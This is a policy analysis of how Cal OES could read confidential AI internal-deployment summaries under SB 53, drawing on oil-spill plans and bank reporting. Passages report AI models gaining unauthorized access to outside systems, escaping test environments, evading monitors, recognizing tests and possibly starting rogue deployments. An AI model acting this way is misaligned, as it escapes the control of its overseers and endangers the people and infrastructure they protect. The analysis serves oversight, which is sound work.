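A non-engineer could have found faults in the plan. Enbridge had calculated its worst case by assuming that the control room would notice a leak and close the valves within eight minutes. For a large spill, it relied on two outside contractors. Crews from the one in Minneapolis needed 10 to 11 hours to drive to Marshall, and crews from the one near Houston arrived three days after Enbridge learned of the spill. EPA officials on the scene had to give Enbridge the names of local firms.

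Enbridge's crews laid absorbent booms across a fast-flowing creek, although the company had acknowledged in its plan that booms don't work in fast, shallow water. Sheets of plywood over the culverts would have held back more oil, but Enbridge did not stock any for that purpose. The NTSB concluded that if PHMSA had reviewed the plan thoroughly, it would have rejected it.

The failure was due to vague rules as well as a small staff. Companies renewed their plans every five years, so about two arrived each week, and 1.5 people could in principle have spent three or four working days on each. That is long enough to call a contractor and ask how far away its trucks are. But the reviewer had no standard for judging the answer, because the rules required equipment to arrive in three waves without specifying how much had to come in each. The NTSB wrote that the regulations effectively let the industry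 decide what an adequate response was and whether it had met that standard.

PHMSA could also have spent its money differently. In 2008 it received about $1.5 million more than EPA from the federal oil spill fund, while EPA ran a much larger review program. But when PHMSA later asked for eight more people to work on oil spills, the final budget did not include them.

By 2016 PHMSA had 7.5 people for 523 plans, or about 70 plans each, and had cleared a large backlog. The extra staff could read the plans properly, but they had no firm standard for rejecting a weak one. The Department of Transportation's audit of the program, based mostly on work from 2013 and 2014, found that the rules still did not specify how much equipment a company needed. PHMSA could not refuse a plan that met those rules, and it had not led an exercise to test one since 2006.

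### Approval as a formality

Three months before the Marshall spill, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers. BP's well beneath the rig released an estimated 172 to 206 million gallons of oil. BP had revised its spill plan for the Gulf, the *Regional Oil Spill Response Plan* (2009, copyright The Response Group), ten months before the explosion, and the Minerals Management Service, which then regulated offshore drilling, had approved it.

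In June 2010, a congressional committee compared BP's plan with those of four other large oil companies. *Lawmakers Attack Plans Oil Companies Had in Place* (Mufson and Eilperin, 2010) reported that each plan ran to more than 500 pages and used the same reassuring language. Four of the five discussed how to protect walruses, which do not live in the Gulf of Mexico. Three listed a phone number for a marine scientist who had died in 2005. According to Oil Change International, an advocacy group that quoted the same newspaper's coverage, one small Texas subcontractor had written all five.

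The walruses in BP's plan became famous because they were funny. They did no harm themselves, but they are evidence that text was copied from one document to another and passed a federal review without anyone questioning an Arctic animal. The more serious fault was in the worst-case chapter, where BP promised that people and equipment "in sufficient quantities" would arrive within hours. PEER, the advocacy group that also tracks chemical accidents, quoted this passage in a press release and asked in the title whether anyone had read the plan.

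The five companies had assured the government that they could handle spills much larger than the one then under way. The national commission that investigated the disaster found that neither industry nor government had been ready. In its recommendations, the commission said BP had no proven way to contain a deepwater blowout quickly, apart from trying to close the valve assembly on top of the well, and called for rigorous government review of future plans. The drilling industry's trade association, IADC, reproduces the recommendations in *Oil Spill Response and Containment*.

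Nobody in the government asked about this, perhaps because the companies submitted the plans as part of their applications to drill. When everyone is waiting for the permit, a reviewer can easily end up checking only whether a required attachment is present and complete. A 500-page plan does well on that test. A ten-page plan in which the company admitted it could not stop a leak a mile down would have been far more useful, but it would have held up the application.

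The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which now does the work, describes a more demanding review. According to its *Oil Spill Response Plans*, staff check whether the details in every section are correct and current, then whether the plan as a whole demonstrates that the company is ready.

Cal OES does not approve internal-use summaries, so no developer can tell the public that the state has cleared its model. But this also means that no one at Cal OES has to sign anything, as someone at PHMSA or the Minerals Management Service did. If the agency only sends an automatic receipt when a summary arrives, it can go for years without anyone having to form an opinion of one.

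### Volume and defensive filing

American banks have had to file suspicious activity reports since 1996. When a customer's transactions look like money laundering, the bank reports them to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau that makes the reports available to investigators. The government left the word "suspicious" vague so that launderers could not learn exactly what would trigger a report. Banks can face large fines for failing to report, such as the $50 million that AmSouth Bank paid in 2004, but they are not fined for reporting an innocent customer.

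The economist Előd Takáts worked out what follows from that imbalance. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, modeled a bank that watches a transfer, gets an imperfect indication of whether it is criminal, and decides whether to file a report. The bank can't convey everything it knows in a short form, so investigators learn little more than whether it filed one. Suppose that a share α of all transfers are money laundering, and that the bank's monitoring classifies a transfer correctly with probability δ. If the bank reports only the transfers that look criminal, the chance that a reported transfer really is money laundering is

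αδ / [αδ + (1 − α)(1 − δ)]

The top of the fraction counts the launderers whom the bank catches. The bottom adds the innocent customers whom it flags by mistake.

Suppose 100 of a bank's 10,000 transfers are laundering, and the bank correctly classifies 90% of both the laundering and the innocent transfers. It flags 90 laundering transfers and 990 innocent ones, so about one report in twelve is a real case. Investigators with time for 100 reports would find about eight cases of laundering. If the bank instead reported all 10,000 transfers to be safe, investigators checking 100 at random would find about one. The government would have far more reports but would learn nothing new from them.

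High fines push a bank toward this outcome. In the example, a transfer that looks clean still has about one chance in 900 of being criminal. If the bank expected investigators to uncover every criminal transfer it failed to report, and expected a $1 million fine for each, not reporting that transfer would cost it about $1,100 on average, so it would file a report whenever the paperwork cost less than that.

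Takáts concluded that the government should lower the fines and charge banks a small fee for each report. The model also implies, oddly, that fines should fall as money laundering becomes more harmful. The government would then investigate more and catch more of a bank's omissions, so a smaller fine would give the bank the same incentive.

The evidence for the model is mixed. Takáts pointed out that in the United States fines and reports had both risen while prosecutions for money laundering had fallen. Other causes could explain that pattern, such as a change in prosecutors' priorities after the attacks of September 2001. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, ran a more careful test in Italy. They compared how many reports banks filed before and after on-site inspections, using other banks as a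 baseline. Inspected banks filed more reports afterward, and not only low-quality ones, so pressure to file does not always produce only low-quality reports. It may matter that the pressure in Italy came from officials who had visited the bank and looked at its records, whereas in the model the bank hears from the government only when it is fined.

The best recent official figures on use concern a simpler filing, the report that banks must submit for any cash transaction above $10,000. A December 2024 study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that banks and other institutions filed about 167 million of these reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. Law enforcement agencies looked at about 5.4 percent of them through FinCEN's search portal, according to regreport.info's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports*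 (2024). That share may understate use, because it leaves out searches that agencies ran on their own internal systems. Much of the problem comes from inflation, because Congress and the Treasury have left the threshold at $10,000 since 1972. If it had been $72,880, the 2023 equivalent, at least 90 percent of the reports would not have been required.

Yet IRS criminal investigators used bank filings of some kind in nearly all of their financial crime cases, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Bank Secrecy Act filings used in most IRS-CI financial crime investigations* (2026). Both figures can be true, since one is a share of filings and the other a share of cases. An investigator who searches the database for a known suspect often finds something, even though most filings in it never match a suspect.

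The use of suspicious activity reports is harder to establish, and after decades of filings the government still can't show with confidence which ones were useful. People who spoke to BuzzFeed News for its investigation of leaked reports said that nobody reads most of them, but that is an informed impression, not a count. The Justice Department is supposed to tell FinCEN how it uses the filings, but ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022) reported GAO's finding that FinCEN received only limited data on this. Anthony (2026), a critic of the reporting rules at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that FinCEN's latest yearly report again left out legally required figures.

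Too few companies file under SB 53 for the number of summaries to overwhelm readers, but a single summary can still hide its most important risk. A developer worried about later blame could describe forty risks at equal length, and readers would struggle to tell which one its own engineers fear. At present, SB 53 probably encourages developers to say very little. If California raises the penalties for omissions without asking developers to rank their risks, they could start padding their summaries instead.

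### Whether an unread filing still does some good

Defenders of mandatory filings reasonably reply that a company required to describe its dangers has to look at them first, even if no official reads the result. They add that the document stays on file, so after an accident investigators can establish what the company knew and promised.

The Marshall case is discouraging on the first point. Enbridge examined its plan twice in the four months before the rupture. The second review responded to a PHMSA bulletin of June 23, 2010, which urged pipeline companies to review their plans in light of the Deepwater Horizon spill. On July 21, four days before the pipeline broke, Enbridge replied that it had reassessed its plan and found it "appropriate for responding to a worst case discharge." It had good reason to take the question seriously, since the worst offshore spill in American history was in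 the news. The oil companies that drilled in the Gulf did even less self-examination, if one subcontractor wrote the same text for all of them.

However, PHMSA had asked Enbridge only whether its resources were adequate, and a company can answer that without checking its equipment. EPA and the Coast Guard require sites under their rules to list each piece of recovery equipment by manufacturer and model and to calculate how much oil it can collect in a day. Under those rules, Enbridge would have needed equipment able to recover 78,750 gallons a day within 12 hours of a spill. The NTSB doubted that Enbridge's equipment would have met even the first or second of the rules' three deadlines. An Enbridge engineer filling in that form would probably have discovered the shortfall before any official saw it. So a filing can make a company examine itself, but only if the company has to do so to complete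 the form.

SB 53 is weak in this respect because a developer can summarize its existing assessments without looking at anything new. The summary might still help inside the company if a senior manager has to read the assessment before deciding what to tell the state.

There is a better case for the filing as a record. The IRS figures support it, since reports that sat unread for years became useful once an investigator had a name to look up. The NTSB could give the exact date of Enbridge's assurances and compare them with what its crews had in their trailers. The NTSB's findings led to recommendations to the company and the government, and PHMSA's review staff grew fivefold. All of that came after the spill. During the response, EPA officials consulted the plan to learn what resources Enbridge had, but found nothing in it about how to handle a spill at any specific location.

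After an AI incident, a stored summary could likewise show Cal OES whether the developer had known of the danger and how it had described it. Keeping the summaries could also deter careless statements, because SB 53 penalizes materially false ones. But stored summaries do not help anyone prepare, and preparation is the reason for sending them to an emergency agency rather than a court archive.

### How one weak link cancels the others

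Each of the five links between a filing and preparedness has some probability of holding, given that the earlier links held. Multiplying the five probabilities gives the chance that a summary describing a real danger leaves California better prepared. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the numbers here are invented for illustration.

| Invented case | Useful content | Reader who understands | In time | Reaches authority | Something to do | Result |
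|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every link fairly strong | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 33% |
| No qualified reader | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4% |
| No qualified reader, all else perfect | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| Reader improved, all else as at first | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 16% |

Even with every link at 0.8, two summaries in three change nothing. If the agency then loses its only qualified reader, and that link falls to 0.1, the chance that a summary changes anything drops to 4 percent. Making every other link perfect, which no real agency could do, would raise the chance only to 10 percent. Improving the reader link to a mediocre 0.4 would raise it more.

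Doubling the strength of any link doubles the result, but a link already at 0.8 has little room to improve. An agency that can afford one more employee should therefore assign that person to the weakest link. Legislatures often demand longer or more frequent filings instead, because content and timing are the links that a statute can most easily change.

The links are less separate in practice than they appear in the table. A reader who understands a summary can call the developer, get the missing detail and learn of a problem before the next filing is due, so a good reader also strengthens the first and third links. A link can also be partly intact, since an official who half understands a warning may still call the right utility.

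### Signs that an auditor could check

An auditor can tell more reliably whether officials read the filings by looking for evidence of it than by asking them, since officials will say yes and most will believe it.

A good first check is whether the agency has sent companies any questions about their filings. PHMSA sent Enbridge none about its plan before approving it. A generalist agency that receives technical summaries from several AI developers should have more questions than a specialist would, since its staff will meet terms and test scores they can't interpret. If Cal OES goes a year without asking any developer what something meant, the most likely explanation is that nobody tried hard to understand the summaries.

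Another sign that an agency reads its filings is that it has sent some back. The Minerals Management Service approved all five of the oil companies' plans, including those that mentioned walruses. Cal OES has no power to reject a summary, but it can ask for a correction or a fuller version, and an auditor can count how often it has done so. A count of zero does not prove neglect, because a handful of careful companies might all file good summaries, but it becomes stronger evidence of neglect with each year that it stays at zero.

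Checking whether staff followed their own procedures will not reveal much, because an agency can complete a short checklist perfectly and learn nothing from the filing. When the Department of Transportation's auditors sampled eleven approved pipeline plans, they found that PHMSA staff had almost always applied the program's guidance, but they concluded that approval did not show whether a plan would work in practice.

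Repeated text is easy to detect with any office computer, so an auditor should compare each developer's summary with its previous one and with those of other developers. A company may have good reason to describe its testing methods in the same words each time. But models change quickly enough that four identical quarterly summaries are hard to explain unless the developer has stopped assessing or has concluded that nobody is reading. The auditor can also try the contact details, a check that might have revealed that the marine scientist was dead.

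The next place to look is the agency's emergency plans, exercises and training. If the agency is using the summaries, some of these should exist or have changed because of one. McLennan County's plan left out West Fertilizer even though the county's committee had the company's forms. Cal OES may not be able to cite a confidential summary in a plan that it shares with hundreds of people, but it can keep an internal note of which filing prompted which change. If an auditor finds no such note after several years, and no official can name an example, the filings are going unread.

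Computer logs can show whether anyone opened the files. In 2024 the Treasury began collecting the names of companies' real owners in a registry, and FinCEN gave six law enforcement agencies access through a pilot program. GAO examined the search records in 2026 and found that the agencies' use fell sharply in October 2024 and stayed generally low through March 2026. Three of the six had left the pilot. FinCEN attributed the decline to lawsuits, changes to the program and a 2025 rule that exempted about 99 percent of the companies that had been required to report. Low use may therefore mean that officials have stopped looking or that there is little left to look at, and an auditor has to find out which. Even frequent use doesn't show that officials took the time to understand what they opened.

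Officials who know about these tests can pass most of them without reading any better, by sending each developer a routine question every quarter and opening every file on the day it arrives. It is harder to fake a test in which the auditor picks one summary at random, about a year old, and asks the agency to produce everything that happened because of it, including notes, questions and answers, briefings to superiors, and changes to plans. Some summaries will rightly have led to no action, but the agency should still have a written record of why.

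## What to ask for in a summary

SB 53 does not specify what the confidential summaries must contain, and even a careful reader can do little with an empty one. It is more specific about public transparency reports. According to the text reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12*, a large developer must cover its risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took to follow its framework.

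There is no similar list for the summaries, even though the recommendations behind the law, by Bommasani and colleagues, called for disclosure "informed by clear standards developed by policymakers". Cal OES also writes on its portal page that "standardized" reporting is required.

Section 22757.12 gives Cal OES no power to impose a form, so any template would probably have to be a request. It could still lead to fuller summaries, because developers have to send something, and a company lawyer who doesn't know what the state wants will tend to write as little as possible. New York's law also requires confidential quarterly summaries, as Charnock, Moreno and colleagues note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026). If both states accepted the same template, companies could write one summary instead of two.

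### What developers already publish

Some developers already publicly describe how they use their AI internally, and Anthropic does so at length. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins with sabotage, the danger that a model uses its access inside the company to undermine the company's work. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the August edition is 186 pages long and that editions come out every three to six months.

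In August Anthropic disclosed that it used its most capable model, which it called Model 2, only internally. Anthropic judged it slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Transparency reports cover only released models, so the public learned of Model 2 only because Anthropic volunteered the information.

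According to a news story on Webull, the company also wrote that AI had made its internal research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. In a separate sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described how it checks what its coding agents have done, screens proposed changes to its code, responds to findings and protects the model's weights. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. A thief could then remove its safety measures, as Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026).

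Other companies have published fewer regular reports, but some details are public. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's statements that its researchers used its coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex versions, and that it monitors its internal coding agents for signs of misbehavior. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together in early 2026. Each company gave METR access to its strongest internal models and private information on how it used and monitored them. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. It judged that the agents could not have made these deployments very hard to stop, but expected that to change within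 months.

An emergency planner who read all of this would learn a lot about the inside of AI companies and little about who else might be hurt. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's sabotage report lists the eight routes to harm that the report covers. Only two have a named victim outside the company, and those victims are other AI developers and major governments. The list does not mention water utilities, hospitals or phone networks.

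The public reports still set a minimum level of detail for the confidential ones. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator Zvi, lists safety failures that Anthropic disclosed in August, including one involving unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. If a company can publish that, it can be at least as frank with a few state officials. When a confidential summary is vaguer than the developer's website, Cal OES should call the developer and ask why.

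### Free text or fixed questions

The simplest guidance would ask for a few pages of prose and leave the rest to the company. Free text lets safety staff begin with whatever worries them most and adapt what they write as the technology changes. A form can go out of date quickly. For example, the section of Anthropic's report titled "Sabotage" in February was titled "Misalignment in High-Stakes Settings" by August. A form also directs attention to the risks its designers thought of, as EPA's chemical list did at West Fertilizer.

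However, free text makes it easy to skip a question without leaving a visible gap. In August 2026 Greg Casar, a Texas congressman, demanded information from Anthropic about security incidents involving its models. The company replied by letter two weeks later that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. In a follow-up letter, Casar's office listed questions the reply had not fully answered, including which models, period and types of test those runs covered, and whether the company could now affirm there were no other incidents. Without those answers, readers can't tell from the number of runs how much Anthropic had left unchecked. Casar's staff found the gaps by comparing the reply with their questions, which a busy agency may not do.

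If the summary is a form with fixed questions, anyone can see when a company has left an answer blank, such as "period covered". Fixed questions also let Cal OES compare one developer with another, and one quarter with the next. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) used them in its survey of AI companies, which has three questions on internal deployments and sixteen on whistleblowing policies. But a company may answer the exact words of a question and volunteer nothing else.

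A short form with one open question at the end would keep most of the advantages of both. Charnock and colleagues suggest four questions to put first, chosen because they burden companies little:

- Which worrying behaviors does the developer watch for, and what would it do if it saw one?
- How do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
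- What share of changes to the systems that train its frontier models does a human expert review, and how?

The open question could ask what the company's safety staff would most want the state to know that the form has not covered.

### Restating everything or reporting changes

If each quarterly summary restates everything, an official who started last week, or who opens the file during an emergency, needs to read only the latest one. But most of the text will be the same as last time, and a reader who has seen it three times may skim past what is new.

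A list of changes lets the reader quickly see what is new. For example, on April 7 Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on the model Claude Mythos Preview, and three days later it added a list of four changes. One clarified that its testers had tried to defeat only one key component of a monitoring system. Someone comparing two long documents could easily miss that edit, but it means the evidence for the monitoring was weaker than the first version had suggested.

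Summaries that report only material changes can miss a large change made up of small ones. Suppose a developer treats any rise of less than five percentage points on a cyberattack test as immaterial, and its model's score rises by four points each quarter. The developer could honestly report "no material change" four times in a row while the score rose by 16 points. Delaney and colleagues want quarterly reports partly to guard against this kind of drift, but the reports will show it only if they also measure change against a fixed starting point.

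A fixed schedule can also miss large changes. Anthropic had Mythos Preview in internal use from February 24 and announced it on April 7. A developer that filed in mid-February and mid-May would have told Cal OES nothing during the six weeks the model was secret. Delaney and colleagues therefore propose that developers send an update within 14 days of anything that undermines their argument that a model is safe to use internally. Charnock and colleagues suggest a report after any significant change or every 90 days, whichever comes first. They concede that developers would have to judge for themselves what is significant, and that frequent triggers could lead to rushed reports.

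Cal OES could ask for a full statement once a year and whenever a developer starts using a markedly stronger model internally. Each quarterly summary would then open with the changes since the last quarter and since the last full statement. The phrase "written updates, as appropriate" in SB 53 leaves room for the extra filings.

### Conclusions, evidence and weak points

A summary is more useful if it gives the reasons for a rating as well as the rating. A rating such as "low risk" is easy to understand, and a thief would learn almost nothing from it, but it can stay the same while the reasons for it weaken. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low in both February and August, so an official who saw only the ratings would have concluded that nothing had changed. But Anthropic was less confident in August because its best tests had saturated, meaning they no longer registered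 improvements in its models, as the security blog ai.rud.is explained in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Sending all the evidence, however, can give an agency more than it can use. Delaney and colleagues recommend a technical annex with the prompts and scoring rules for every test, which would suit an auditor but not an emergency agency with two positions for this work. A large body of evidence can also be too reassuring. Some developers present theirs as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a safety case cannot rule out unknown risks, so it may create a false sense of safety.

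The most useful evidence for a generalist shows where the conclusion might be wrong. Delaney and colleagues ask companies to give the strongest counterarguments to their own conclusions, state their uncertainty, and explain why they left out any kind of evidence a reader would expect. An official doesn't need to understand the tests to use this. For example, if a developer writes that its rating depends on a monitor that covers every internal agent, Cal OES can ask each quarter whether the monitor still covers them all.

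A company may not know its own weak points. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that Anthropic uses to stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with its models. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic did not notice for most of a year, so even an honest summary of its safeguards would have omitted the gap. Asking what share of traffic each safeguard covers, and how the company last checked, might have led someone to look.

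### What an emergency planner would add

Delaney and colleagues wrote their guide mainly for developers' safety teams, and their main table of what to report covers test scores, signs of misaligned behavior, staff vetting and access controls. The table by Charnock and colleagues covers similar ground. Neither has a row for who outside the company could be hurt or whom to call. A planner would want answers to these questions as well:

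- Which outside systems could the model harm? "Critical infrastructure" is too broad to act on, but a type of pump controller tells the state which utilities to contact. Cal OES could also use the answer in its separate analysis of AI threats to infrastructure, which Public.Law sets out.
- How quickly could the harm happen, counting from the model's first unauthorized step?
- How would the company notice, how long would that take, and which uses would it miss? In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic states that it has extended its offline monitoring, which checks activity after the fact, to "most" other internal use of its frontier agents. A planner would ask about the rest, and about the delay.
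- Who answers the phone at night, and can that person stop the model without anyone else's approval?
- What can the company switch off, how long does it take, and what would carry on regardless? Stolen weights would still be in the thief's hands, and any software that the model had planted on a victim's computers would stay there.
- Who else is running the model? Anthropic wrote that its reported incidents took place in other organizations' environments, so a summary limited strictly to internal use could leave out the riskiest tests.

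The answers about speed, detection and shutdown are most useful together, and a planner can combine them without knowing how the model works. Suppose a monitor checks agents' logs every six hours, staff need an hour to confirm an alarm, and stopping the model takes 30 minutes. In the worst case, the model runs for seven and a half hours after its first unauthorized step. If the model needs four hours to disable a utility's pumps, the state can't rely on the shutdown and has to make sure the utility can run its pumps by hand. If the monitor instead raises an alarm within ten minutes, the company can stop the model within an hour and 40 minutes, well before the pumps fail.

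### Two summaries of the same length

Corvane, a hypothetical company, has an unreleased model that can get into the control systems of water utilities. The company could send Cal OES either of the following summaries. Each is 102 words long, and Corvane's lawyers could defend every sentence in both.

| Subject | Empty summary | Useful summary |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Corvane continues to assess and manage the risks of internal use of its frontier models in line with its published framework. | Since May 4 our 900 engineers have used Model R, which attacks computer systems better than anything we sell. |
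| Abilities | Assessments this quarter covered a broad range of risks, and cyber capabilities rose in line with industry trends. | In tests it took over simulated water-pump controllers in 7 of 20 attempts, usually within four hours. |
| Problems | No critical safety incidents occurred this quarter, and the company keeps improving its robust, multi-layered safeguards. | Twice in those tests it evaded our monitor. We fixed the flaw but have not retested. |
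| Detection | Comprehensive monitoring gives Corvane strong visibility into how its staff and systems use these models. | The monitor reads agents' logs every six hours, so a real intrusion could succeed before we noticed. |
| Shutdown | Corvane maintains procedures for suspending a model and considers the remaining overall risk to be low. | We can stop every copy in 30 minutes, but not remove software it left on a utility's machines. |
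| Contact | The company welcomes continued dialogue with the state and invites questions through its public policy team. | Our duty officer, on 555-0142, answers at all hours and can order the shutdown alone. |

The empty line about the model refers Cal OES to a document already on Corvane's website. The useful line names the model, so officials can follow it from quarter to quarter, and gives a start date, so they can see how long Corvane took to report it. It also compares the model with Corvane's products, which shows that utilities have not yet faced an attacker this capable using anything Corvane sells.

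A summary that describes a model's abilities as "in line with industry trends" is too vague, because the phrase would be true of both harmless and dangerous improvements. If the summary mentions "water-pump controllers," Cal OES would know which utilities to call. The attack succeeded in 7 of 20 attempts, but with so few attempts the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18 to 57 percent. The controllers were also simulated, so a planner should take the figure as evidence that the attack is possible, not as a forecast.

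Corvane's model evaded the monitor twice, but the company can truthfully report no critical safety incidents because SB 53's definition excludes deception that a company's own tests were designed to elicit. Corvane admits that it has not retested the fix, so Cal OES can ask next quarter whether it has.

"Strong visibility" doesn't specify how long Corvane would take to notice an attack. The useful line gives that time as six hours, and the line on abilities gives four hours for an attack, so an official who compares them can see that the pumps could fail before anyone at Corvane looked at the logs.

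The empty line on shutdown mentions procedures without any sign that they work. The useful line gives a time and a limit: the utility's engineers would still have to clean their own machines after Corvane stopped the model. As a contact, a public policy team is right for questions about legislation, but it's unlikely to answer at three in the morning and probably can't switch anything off.

The useful summary takes no more technical knowledge to read than the empty one, and it doesn't have to be alarming. In a quiet quarter, Corvane might report that Model R failed in all 20 attempts and that the monitor's coverage had not changed. Cal OES would then have good reason to move on to other work.

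### Whether a form would encourage box-ticking

Critics of templates can point to the Marshall oil spill, before which Enbridge had affirmed on a 16-part federal questionnaire that its plan was adequate. A form makes it easy for a company to look compliant and for an agency to look busy. It can also lower standards, because a developer that would have written eight frank pages may send two once it knows the state will accept two. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers could treat any proposed standard as the most they need to do.

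SB 53's ban on misleading statements gives company lawyers another reason to resist precise questions, because "30 minutes" is much easier to prove false than "robust." The good-faith exception should protect a company that tested its shutdown and reported the result honestly, but a cautious lawyer may still prefer to write "robust."

Free text doesn't solve these problems, as the Gulf oil companies' 500-page plans showed. It is better to ask questions that a company can't answer without checking something, as EPA and the Coast Guard do about spill equipment. If Cal OES asks whether a developer has adequate shutdown procedures, the developer will say yes. If it asks on what date the developer last stopped every copy of its strongest internal model, and how many minutes that took, a developer that has never tried this must either admit that or run the test.

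Answers will still become less informative as companies learn to copy last quarter's text. Cal OES could change one question each quarter and ask for the date of every test, which would make old answers obvious. A developer determined to reveal nothing could still answer every question with true but useless statements, and Cal OES could do little except ask again.

A voluntary form might be most valuable as a trial for a mandatory one. In November, the Governor of California announced recommendations that include requiring companies to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models. If the Legislature takes this up, legislators could see from a few quarters of completed forms which questions companies answer properly and which they evade.

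## Reading and checking the summaries with a small staff

The governor's 2026–27 budget proposed $618,000 a year for Cal OES's two SB 53 positions. According to the March agenda of the Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee, the money was for setting up one channel for incident reports and another for the confidential summaries. The request did not mention reading the reports or summaries. The same budget item included $668,000 and three positions to help cities and counties plan for rescuing pets in evacuations, and two positions at the state's cybersecurity center to write a playbook on AI and cybersecurity.

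The Attorney General, who enforces SB 53, would get eight positions and $2.2 million in the first year. That is four times as many positions as Cal OES would have, although the summaries do not go to the Attorney General under the act. In March, committee staff recommended leaving all these requests open, so the Legislature may have settled on other numbers.

Cal OES has hired at least one person who knows the subject. Michael Chen worked on the Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues, a guide to implementing SB 53, while at the University of Oxford, and the report lists him as now at Cal OES. It doesn't give his job title, so he may not work on the filings, but he is an obvious person to ask.

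### Hours against filings

How closely two people can check the summaries depends on how many companies file and how much other work the staff have. Each person works about 1,750 hours a year after holidays, leave and training, so Cal OES would have about 3,500 hours. Staff must also review developers' incident reports, run the portal and prepare the annual report to the Legislature, which could take up much of that time. In November, the Governor of California referred to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments, and he wants companies to report more of them.

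Nobody has published the number of companies that file, so the figures below are assumptions.

| Assumption | Moderate load | Heavy load |
|---|---|---|
| Staff hours a year | 3,500 | 3,500 |
| Share left for summaries | half | a quarter |
| Developers filing | 6 | 12 |
| Summaries a year, at four each | 24 | 48 |
| Hours per summary | 73 | 18 |

Even under the heavy load, each summary gets more than two working days. Before the Marshall spill, the pipeline regulator's reviewer had only a little longer for each spill plan, and lack of time was not the main reason a bad plan got through.

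The summaries won't arrive evenly, because developers choose their own schedules and many will probably choose the end of the calendar quarter. If six arrive in the same week, two readers will have about twelve hours between them for each one. Cal OES can't set the dates, but it can ask developers to spread them out.

More hours would not make up for missing expertise. One summary might concern network intrusion, another pathogens, and a third a model that hides what it is doing from its developer. Hardly anyone knows all three subjects well. In 73 hours, a reader with no background in security can find out what a pump controller is and phone a utility about it, which is worth doing, but is unlikely to learn whether the developer's test was hard enough to be informative. With only two positions, one resignation could also leave the agency with nobody who follows the subject.

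### A reading procedure

Staff should begin with a log, which takes about an hour and requires no expertise. They write down when the summary arrived, what period it covers, which models it names, who sent it and when the next one is due. The due date is set only in the developer's own letter in Cal OES's files, so nobody will notice a late filing unless staff have copied the date into the log.

The next step is to compare each summary with the previous quarter's. Any word processor can mark the differences. Suppose Corvane, the invented company whose useful summary described attacks on water-pump controllers, files again three months later.

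| Last quarter | This quarter | Question for Corvane |
|---|---|---|
| 900 engineers use Model R | 1,400 staff use Models R and S | What can Model S do, and when did staff start using it? |
| Took over simulated pump controllers in 7 of 20 attempts | Took over simulated pump controllers in 9 of 40 attempts | Was it the same test, with the same time limit? |
| The monitor reads agents' logs every six hours | The monitor reads agents' logs regularly | How often does it read them now? |
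| We fixed the flaw but have not retested | No mention | Does the fix work? |

The fall in the success rate in the second row, from 35 percent to about 23 percent, may not be a real improvement. With so few attempts, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance, and Corvane may have changed the test. A tired reader would miss the change in the last row, because nothing in the new summary is wrong. It leaves out a sentence that was in the old one, which only someone comparing the two documents will see.

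After that, staff should compare the summary with whatever the developer has published. Anthropic's August risk report includes a section on the limitations of its argument about misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developer's intentions. These include the chance that models recognize tests more often than the company believes, and the chance that their abilities jump suddenly as they get bigger. If a confidential summary leaves out such doubts, staff should ask the developer about them.

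The same report opens with changes to Anthropic's policy, including updated thresholds for automated AI research and for chemical and biological weapons. A company could truthfully state in two consecutive filings that its models were below its threshold, even though it had moved the threshold in between. An official can learn of such a change from the contents page.

Comparing developers is the one check that Cal OES may be better placed to make than any company. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The same outside partner built all four tests and mistakenly left the models connected to the open internet, while the instructions told them they were in a simulation without it. Any other developer that used the partner would have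 had good reason to check its own tests. An agency that receives summaries from several companies can ask each one whether it used the partner and has checked its tests, without waiting for a second company to discover the problem.

Staff then write their questions for the developer. Even a competent reader might have many. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the evaluation group METR had the unredacted report, including five passages missing from the public version, and still put more than two dozen questions to Anthropic. Cal OES cannot force a developer to answer, but it can record which questions the developer ignored and repeat them next quarter.

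The last step is to refer whatever the staff can't settle. A claim about pump controllers goes to the cybersecurity center, and a claim about pathogens goes to someone in public health. A statement that looks false goes to the Attorney General, to the extent the law lets Cal OES share the document.

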